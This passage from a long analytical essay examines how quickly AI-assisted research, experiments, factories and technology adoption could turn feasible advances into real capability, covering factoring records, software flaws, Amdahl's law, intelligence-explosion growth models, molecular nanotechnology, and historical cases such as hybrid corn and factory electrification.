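Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried to skip steps in this way using other algebraic identities, and failed, so lack of attention was not the obstacle here either. The trick works with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, because its structure is unusually sparse. The missing idea was to combine this identity with conversions that researchers had designed for the opposite purpose, which was to prove that the matrix question was hard.

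### The factoring records

In 1991 the company RSA published a list of numbers as a factoring challenge. The public record from 2020 until September 2026 was RSA-250, an 829-bit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the calculation took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. He used the same general algorithm and open-source software as before, but Cognition's Devin coding agents helped him adapt the software to graphics processors (GPUs) and tune it. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that the job took about 4,900 GPU-days over two weeks, worth some $414,000. The most expensive stage cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best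 publicly known methods. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, which he announced in *RSA-896* (2026). He too used idle GPUs, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that he expected RSA-260 to cost about three times as much and considered it "certainly feasible". A well-funded team could presumably have factored it in 2020, but labour was the obstacle, since few people wanted to spend months rewriting difficult software for a contest that no longer paid prizes.

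Labour will not be enough to factor the 2048-bit RSA keys in common use. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one with the same algorithm would be about 35 billion times as hard as the September record.

### How long these results had waited

As with inventions, a problem can exist long before everything needed to solve it is available. The last column of the table therefore counts the wait from when the last of the identified prerequisites became available.

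| Result | How long the problem had stood | Main obstacle | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | 80 years | Attention in the wrong direction, and knowledge in separate fields | Unclear |
| Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 | 57 years | A new idea | Up to about 40 years |
| Faster shortest paths | 64 years | A new idea | About 6 years, since a conversion published in 2020 |
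| Faster 3SUM | 31 years as a formal hypothesis | A new idea | About 10 years, since a conversion published in 2016 |
| RSA-260 | 6 years since the previous record | Labour | About 6 years |

Hindsight affects these dates, as it does Potter's, but the table is still good evidence for premise 1 in mathematics and computing. For years, able people did not find several important results, although no physical obstacle prevented them.

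### What AI has not solved

Famous successes can't show how often AI fails. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tries to be more systematic by listing 717 open problems from papers in which AI did substantial work. Of these, 103 remain open and 93 are partly resolved, which leaves as many as 521 resolved. But researchers rarely write papers about failures, and 36 of the problems date from 2026, so those 36 can hardly have been open for long. The oldest problem the survey lists as fully resolved is a question that Srinivasa Ramanujan posed in 1913, which the Norwegian mathematician Trygve Nagell had already answered in 1948.

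A fairer test uses problems chosen in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses what seem to be the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open in September 2026. Some carry large prizes, and solving any of them would very probably require important new ideas. The number solved over the next few years will be a better guide than any count of past successes to how many advances remain that need only reasoning and computing.

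Many older questions also remain open. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that nobody knows a substantially faster way to tell whether three of *n* points in a plane lie on one line. Their algorithm doesn't help, because the known conversions turn the problem it solves into this one, not the reverse. It also doesn't affect the belief that some logical puzzles require searching nearly every combination. The larger question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, was still open in late November.

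Elliptic curves illustrate the limits of search. These curves are given by equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and the rank of a curve measures how rich it is in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A single curve is enough to set a record, and mathematicians can verify it by examining its solutions. Whether ranks have an upper limit is still unknown, and no number of new records could prove that there is no limit. Such a proof requires an argument about infinitely many curves, and neither people nor machines have found one so far.

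### Software flaws as a stock

Undiscovered software flaws are the closest thing to a stock of unrealised advances that anybody counts. Whoever finds a serious flaw gains a capability, and a tester can usually confirm the flaw quickly on a private copy of the program. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to *Krebs on Security*.

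Some of the increase may come from flaws in new programs. But much of it probably comes from old flaws that people could have found earlier if they had had time to look, so the main obstacle was a shortage of labour.

These figures count what people take out of the stock and leave open how much remains. Ecologists face the same difficulty with fish in a lake, and their solution works here too. If two teams search a program independently, then

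total flaws ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both.

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400, of which the teams have found 160 and missed 240. If 64 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 125 and the teams would have missed only 9. The method tends to give too low a total, because both teams find the easy flaws first.

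The overlap also determines how well defence works. Attackers and defenders search the same programs for flaws, and once a flaw is repaired, nobody can use it against a system whose owner has installed the repair. An invention, by contrast, remains useful to its inventor after a rival copies it. In the example with the small overlap, repairing all 100 flaws the first team found would leave the second team with 60 of its 80. With the large overlap, it would leave the second team with only 16.

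In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use the model to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice. If it wasn't, its main effect was to make each flaw more valuable to whoever had the model.

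Restricted access gave its holders an advantage because they could search widely used programs with a tool that others lacked. This advantage could only be temporary. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, and by October openly downloadable models were six or seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. Many more people could then find any flaw that defenders had not repaired.

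Repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent therefore had a recorded fix. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm each report, write a correction and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. But faster discovery evidently does little for security until people can also repair flaws faster.

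### From a result to a product

A proof is finished when the checker accepts it, but a product also has to be useful at a price somebody will pay. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the work by a factor of

1,000,000^0.121 ≈ 5.3,

if nothing else changed. In reality, methods with such low exponents have enormous fixed costs, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. The gain for 3SUM is smaller still. With a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the extra complexity of the algorithm would cost far more than that.

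The factoring records have a more direct use. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. But an attacker would gain only what those keys protect, and the owners can replace them with longer ones.

Many valuable goals also lack a quick test. A new battery or drug needs physical trials, and no program can grade open-ended work like a business plan or a military strategy, where AI has improved less. The 2026 results therefore support premise 2 most strongly for advances that are themselves software. For example, a company that finds a cheaper way to run its own computers can measure the saving the same day and start using the method the next day.

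## Advances that need experiments and factories

Many of the advances that would matter most in industry or war need physical tests and then a factory. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on how much a very capable actor could shorten the testing and construction.

### How slow steps limit the speed-up

Suppose that nobody can shorten a share *s* of a project's time, and that the actor does everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

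1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. Suppose a ten-year project includes three years of unavoidable waiting. If the actor does the other seven years' work 100 times faster, the project still takes just over three years, a speed-up of about 3.3. If the unavoidable waiting were half a year, the project would take about seven months, a speed-up of about 17.

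| Share that nobody can shorten | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once slow steps take up most of the time, the actor gains far more by avoiding them. It might replace a prototype with a simulation, or run ten tests at once instead of one after another. So *s* depends partly on how well the actor plans the project, and much of the disagreement about speed is about how low *s* could go.

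### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in detail that technological progress could become fast. They define a "technology explosion" as a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress. They calculate that if the century from 1925 had been compressed into a decade, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test.

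Their model allows for two reasons why extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so 100 times as many make progress only about 30 times faster. They also find the easy ideas first, which leaves harder ones for later. In the model,

growth rate of technology = *αS*^0.75 / *A*^2.4,

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and *α* is a constant. Making progress ten times faster requires about 21.5 times as much effort at once. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of the usual 4. After ten years it has to be

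21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

times its original level. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The model converts this into more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

So far the model counts only thinking. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds physical work and equipment, *P*, to thinking, *C*:

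*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3.

The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. With the same laboratories and 1,000 times as much thinking, research effort rises about 126-fold and progress is at first about 38 times faster. This formula has no ceiling, because enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, whereas Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 1/*s*. The choice between the two formulas therefore matters more than the exact growth rate of AI.

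Another note considers what happens if researchers finish all the work that can be done in parallel and are then left mostly waiting for experiments that must be run one after another. Ten million times as much effort would then make progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

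They offer three reasons. Overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow fields. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth putting millions of years of research labour into designing the best ones and analysing the results. Developers could also train AI researchers specifically for research, in many fields at once. The first reason adds little support to the argument about decisive power, because a century of progress in mathematics would count towards the average but would not give a country a working missile defence.

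The stock of feasible advances would also grow as a fast developer drew on it, because new technologies make others possible, as light engines did for the aeroplane. If each advance makes *r* further advances feasible on average, and *r* is below 1, an initial stock of *N* yields *N*/(1 − *r*) in total. The illustrative stock of 22 major inventions would yield 44 if *r* were 0.5 and 220 if it were 0.9. If *r* were 1 or more, the stock would never run out. Nobody has measured *r*. But the later advances arrive in generations, since nobody could test an aeroplane before having the engine. If each generation needs two years of building and testing, ten generations take 20 years, however quickly the developer thinks.

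### The "thinkism" objection

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His essay *Thinkism*, from The Technium, mocks a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better nanotechnology. Kelly objects that nobody could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary data. He adds that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

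AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has undermined Kelly's protein example, though it also partly supports his argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AlphaFold did in one year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years. But it could replace further experiments because DeepMind had trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

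*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimental work: run each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. A thousand month-long experiments take 83 years one after another but only a month in parallel. If each batch has to guide the next, ten batches of 100 take ten months. Robots that screen chemicals already work this way. But a test of whether a treatment keeps people alive for ten more years can't be completed in a month.

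The benefit of choosing experiments better is harder to assess. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. As evidence that a little information can reveal a lot, it notes that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 42 pixels. But they could do this only because they had already seen many faces, including his, so this example also depends on earlier data.

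The Second World War is better evidence. *Think Twice* credits the war's six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation went three or four times faster than before. This overstates the war's effect, since Britain already had working radar stations and a German jet flew a few days before the fighting began. Governments were largely paying to develop existing ideas, which is close to what premise 2 describes. Their budgets were enormous, yet the guessed speed-up is about what Amdahl's law gives when 30 per cent of the time cannot be shortened. Kelly also expects AI to accelerate discovery, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how much.

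### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, who helped to run the experiment in the Indian weaving mills, has also studied how much research it takes to keep an economy growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the identity

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen by somewhat less than half, so research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, has fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For crop yields, and for deaths from cancer and heart disease, research productivity falls by about 5 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every 14 years.

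Bloom and colleagues find the same decline in figures for the whole economy, which include new fields. They use these figures to answer the objection that new fields replace exhausted ones, as electric power followed steam and gene editing followed the semiconductor.

This decline means a technology explosion would take more effort, but does not rule one out. The estimate that 620 times as much effort is required already includes the decline, because MacAskill and Moorhouse took the 2.4 in their formula from Bloom's work. An actor that went through a decade's ideas in a year would reach the harder ones sooner.

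Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In 45 years of data on American firms, patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth held fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy group EIG, suggests possible causes, including slower diffusion of ideas between firms, slower growth in the labour force and the political influence of large companies. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

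Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms may now patent smaller ideas than they used to. But if Fort and colleagues are right, a very capable actor would find inventing easier than Bloom's figures imply, and its main obstacles would be in putting the inventions to use.

### Which steps AI has shortened

Drug development shows how uneven the speed-up can be. The process takes about ten years, and companies that use AI usually speed up only one small part of it, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was one of the first AI-designed drugs to reach human trials. It did so in 12 months instead of the usual five years or so, according to IntuitionLabs (2025), which sells AI services to drug companies. The drug's developers dropped it after the first phase of trials.

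If it had succeeded and the remaining steps had taken the usual five years, the total would have fallen from ten years to six, a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even instant design would only have doubled the speed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to measure the result. In osteoporosis, a rat model predicts human responses unusually well, and about 84 per cent of final-phase trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet those trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

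Some of that waiting is avoidable. A trial can finish sooner if regulators accept an early sign, such as bone density, instead of waiting for fractures, but the effort to qualify that measure took 12 years. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that sites there take about half as long to start treating patients as sites in the United States.

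Better predictions may also produce more drugs without making any single drug arrive sooner. About one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, but each would take as long to develop as before. There is little sign of this so far. *Uneven Frontiers*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in the industry, reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade while American approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Sceptics quoted in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) fear that the failure rate could stay around 90 per cent.

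By the autumn of 2026 no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that beat a rival in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's (2026) *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The regulator should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

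Robots have shortened some laboratory work too. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixed, heated and analysed powders around the clock, and its developers reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the analysis had misidentified known compounds as new. The A-Lab evidently sped up making samples more than it improved identifying them.

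In construction, Future Timeline (2026) describes a robotic system whose makers say it installs up to 24 solar modules an hour per worker. That is nearly double the usual rate in the region, but far below the hundredfold gains in the table.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Since *s* varies so much between technologies, an average for all of them says little about any particular weapon or industry. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed estimating development times one technology at a time:

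1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that can land in another star system and build copies of itself.
2. State what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to determine whether a machine that nobody can yet build would work. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations and the writer Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which was about 19 years ahead of its time. Clarke saw that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals to nearly the whole world.

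Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much worse if it included failures. Clarke also expected his satellites to be crewed space stations, so he was wrong about much of the machinery even though he was right about the orbits. Exploratory engineering has been better at showing that something can work than at predicting when it will, but the third step requires a time estimate.

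The proposal includes a useful test for what future AI could build, even though we don't know what that AI will be like. The test is whether a billion AI systems, each only as good as the best human experts, could build a given technology within a few years. If they could, more intelligent systems could too. Failure would be less conclusive, because more intelligent systems might find a faster way to build it.

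### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Epoch AI could think of only one public estimate of this kind, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* estimates how quickly solar power could expand if robots did all the work. The calculation starts from the energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy used to build it. For ordinary panels this is about a year, partly because manufacturers make them to last 25 years.

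Binder's solar panels need to last only one year. They consist of a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes about 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

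The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and they matter more when growth is fast, because each has had less time to repay what went into it. For this design, the maximum daily growth rate *g* satisfies

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1,

where the second term represents the factories. The solution is about 0.054, or 5.4 per cent a day, which doubles the system in 13 days. Time for processing materials and building factories raises this to 16 days, and four versions of the design range from 9 to 23. At 16 days per doubling, a system that began with one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, would pass the world's present power use of 18,000 gigawatts in under eight months.

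These figures are limits on how fast energy production could grow. Binder thinks that making robots, vehicles and chips could slow that growth, because they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. The design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100,000 gigawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and a different design might avoid caesium. No manufacturer yet makes the design's double-layer perovskite cells at scale, and a catalyst that must survive a year in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

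Binder also allows for decades of engineering advances without estimating how quickly AI could make them. The result therefore shows how fast the system could multiply once somebody had it, but not how long it would take to develop, and premise 2 depends on that development time. Development includes testing, and showing that a panel survives a year outdoors takes a year unless engineers trust accelerated tests.

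Growth with existing technology would be slower but would need no such development. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. That looks demanding because power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years to build, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in ten months. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown such an expansion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

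Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that industrial expansion will start later than the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. At first AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that double about once a year would come next, followed eventually by nanotechnology that could copy itself in days or weeks.

### Molecular nanotechnology

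The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea of molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper and two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). In his designs, a tiny arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond forms only there. Vast numbers of arms repeating this step could build large objects with nearly every atom in its intended place. They could also build more arms, so a small factory could quickly become a large one. *Nanosystems* is a detailed work of exploratory engineering, with calculations of the stiffness, friction and error rates of parts that nobody could make.

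Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. To control a reaction, an assembler would need enough "fingers" to hold all the atoms around it, and there would be no room for them. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that an assembler's arms would position whole molecules and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. He added that cells already contain molecular machines that build things, such as the ribosome, which makes proteins.

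In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that biological machines of this kind work in water and cannot make materials like steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his proposals did not depend on biological chemistry.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. But the ribosome shows only that a molecular machine can make proteins, not that one could make diamond. In 2006 a review by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and called for experiments. Kelly could fairly cite this as an example of his point, because two decades of able argument and calculation had left the question open.

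Laboratories have demonstrated some of the simplest steps. In 1989 researchers at IBM moved 35 xenon atoms one by one to spell "IBM". In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back by mechanical force alone. Moving atoms one at a time is too slow for manufacturing anything large. At one atom a second, placing a gram of carbon would take more than a million billion years, so Drexler's proposal depends on arms that can build more arms.

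Chemistry and biology offer another route. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a chosen order, but it needed about 12 hours to make each link, while a ribosome makes many links a second. Researchers can also fold DNA into planned shapes and design proteins that do not occur in nature. David Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on protein design. AI has made protein design much faster, and a laboratory can often make and test a new protein within weeks. A very capable actor would therefore probably advance faster by this route than by building rigid machines from diamond. It is unclear how close proteins could bring it to the general-purpose factories that Drexler described.

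Even those factories would face ordinary limits on energy. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* calculates that a nanotechnological system that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need weeks to double. One that used all its power when and where it was generated might double in several days.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Whether that is plausible depends on how many generations of tools the agents would need, each used to build the next. If they needed 20, and each took two months to build and test, the work would take more than three years even if design were instant. Six generations would take one year. These numbers are invented for illustration, but chemists and engineers could begin to replace them with estimates,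 as Epoch AI proposes.

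## How new methods come into use, and why some stall

A product that works and that factories can make may still take decades to come into common use. Long adoption lags like this enlarge the stock of unrealised advances that premise 1 needs, but they can also hold back a fast developer, which has to put its own inventions to use before it gains much from them.

### The spread of hybrid corn

In the early 1930s American companies began selling hybrid corn seed, which breeders produce by crossing different strains of corn. It yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary seed. Farmers in Iowa adopted it years before farmers in Alabama, and they switched faster once they started. The economist Zvi Griliches tried to explain such differences in *Hybrid Corn* (1957).

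Almost everywhere, the share of corn land under hybrids followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common explanation for this shape is that people copy neighbours who have already tried the new thing. At the start there are few neighbours to copy, and at the end there are few people left to persuade. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each area:

share in use = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*b*(*t* − *m*))).

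*K* is the ceiling, the share that finally adopts. The slope *b* is the speed of adoption, and *m* is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling. Use climbs from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling in four years with a slope of 1, and in eight years with a slope of 0.5. Griliches marked the start of adoption, which he called the origin, as the year in which hybrids covered 10 per cent of an area's corn land.

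Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that profit accounted for much of the regional variation in when farmers began planting hybrid corn, how quickly its use spread, and what share of corn acreage it eventually reached. Hybrids reached 10 per cent of corn acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, and in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948, mainly because a hybrid that did well in one climate often failed in another. Breeders had to develop new strains for each region, and seed companies went first to the regions that planted the most corn. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

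Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. A 15 to 20 per cent increase in yield meant 7.5 to 10 more bushels an acre on land that yielded 50, but only 3 to 4 on land that yielded 20. Even in Iowa, farmers doubted the new seed at first, and almost none used it for all their corn the first time they planted it. The share of land eventually planted with hybrids also depended on the gain. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 per cent in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where the seed often did not pay.

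Alabama farmers had hardly any hybrid seed worth buying in 1940, so hybrid corn was not a neglected opportunity there. Profit does not fully explain adoption, though. Griliches could not say which farmers would go first, and in the South he found it hard to separate the effect of poor land from that of poverty. He later noted that his curve also took the passage of time as given, so it described how a method spread without explaining why this took time.

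### Forty-five years, on average

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred the lags from how use of each technology grew in each country. A technology's growth curves look much alike across countries but start at different times. If one country reaches every level of use 20 years after another, it presumably adopted the technology 20 years later.

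On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, repeated the analysis with 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and energy, and found an average lag of 41 years.

Most of those countries were far from the technological frontier, so the averages overstate the delay for a leading power. Within the United States, most of the 265 new technologies and practices that Arnulf Grübler studied took 15 to 30 years to spread, according to an early draft of *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2014). Even large firms can be slow. Half of the major American iron and steel companies took more than ten years to adopt an improved type of coke oven that all of them eventually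 used.

A technology can also arrive in a country without coming into wide use there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology, but falling further behind in how much they use it. This may be why people disagree about whether adoption is speeding up. New technologies reach more people sooner than they once did, but those people may not soon reorganise their work around them.

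### What the 17 years in medicine measure

Doctors and health officials often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. One origin of the figure is Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a review published in 2000. They took nine procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography, and divided each one's current rate of use by the years since a landmark trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so reaching half of eligible patients would take

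50 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 15.6 years.

Earlier steps, such as getting the research published, bring the total to 17.

The figure is therefore the time to reach half the patients, not all of them, calculated as if use grew in a straight line rather than an S-curve. The time also varies widely between treatments and tests. By the same calculation, cholesterol screening would reach half of patients in eight or nine years, but clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks would take about 45.

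Other researchers have also arrived at 17 years, but the number is less solid than their agreement suggests. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays in medical research and found few that were comparable. Three arrived at 17 years by measuring different stretches of the process. Only Balas and Boren's study followed research all the way into practice. One of its components was a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the upper end would raise the total to about 23 years.

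Some of the delay is also worthwhile, because new treatments can be useless, and testing whether they work and are safe takes time. Doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it helped.

### Factories built for steam

Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but they did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1919. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The building had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that many owners at first just added electric motors to this arrangement, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. That saved some energy but left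 the factory much as it was.

The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Engineers could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) places the whole change from shafts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930.

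The economic historian Paul David argued that the delay was mostly a sensible response to costs. For example, an old factory might cost $100,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $80,000 plus $30,000 a year to pay for the new building. An owner whose old factory is still sound would save $10,000 a year by keeping it. But an owner who has to build anyway would pay $30,000 a year for either type of building, so they would save $20,000 a year by choosing electricity. The new design therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or industry expands.

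Cheaper electricity from regional power companies and a boom in investment sped up the electrification of factories after the First World War. The electric share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Electricity was only part of the reason. The end of mass immigration had raised real wages by 50 to 70 per cent, which gave employers a strong incentive to organise labour better. But productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if a technology useful to all of them had come into use.

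A newcomer with no old factories avoids this delay. That could favour an actor that builds its industry from nothing over an established power that has to replace what it already owns. The robot factories Binder describes are an example of industry built this way.

### Workers with a reason to resist

Sialkot in Pakistan makes about 30 million footballs a year. Workers use a press and a metal die to cut the pentagons and hexagons for each ball from sheets of artificial leather. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) designed a new die based on the densest way to pack pentagons on a flat surface. It cut the cost of material for each pentagon by 6.76 per cent and total costs by about 1 per cent. In an industry with profit margins of 8 per cent, that would raise profits by more than a tenth if prices stayed the same.

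In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms received its value in cash, $300, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected rapid adoption and planned to study how the die would spread to the other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms and one of the 79 had used it for more than 1,000 balls.

That last firm, one of the largest in the city, had bought 40 of the dies, possibly because it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus. More than 90 per cent of the other firms paid by the piece. Cutters worked more slowly while learning to use the new die, so those on piece rates would lose money while the owner kept the savings. Some cutters told their employers that the die did not work well.

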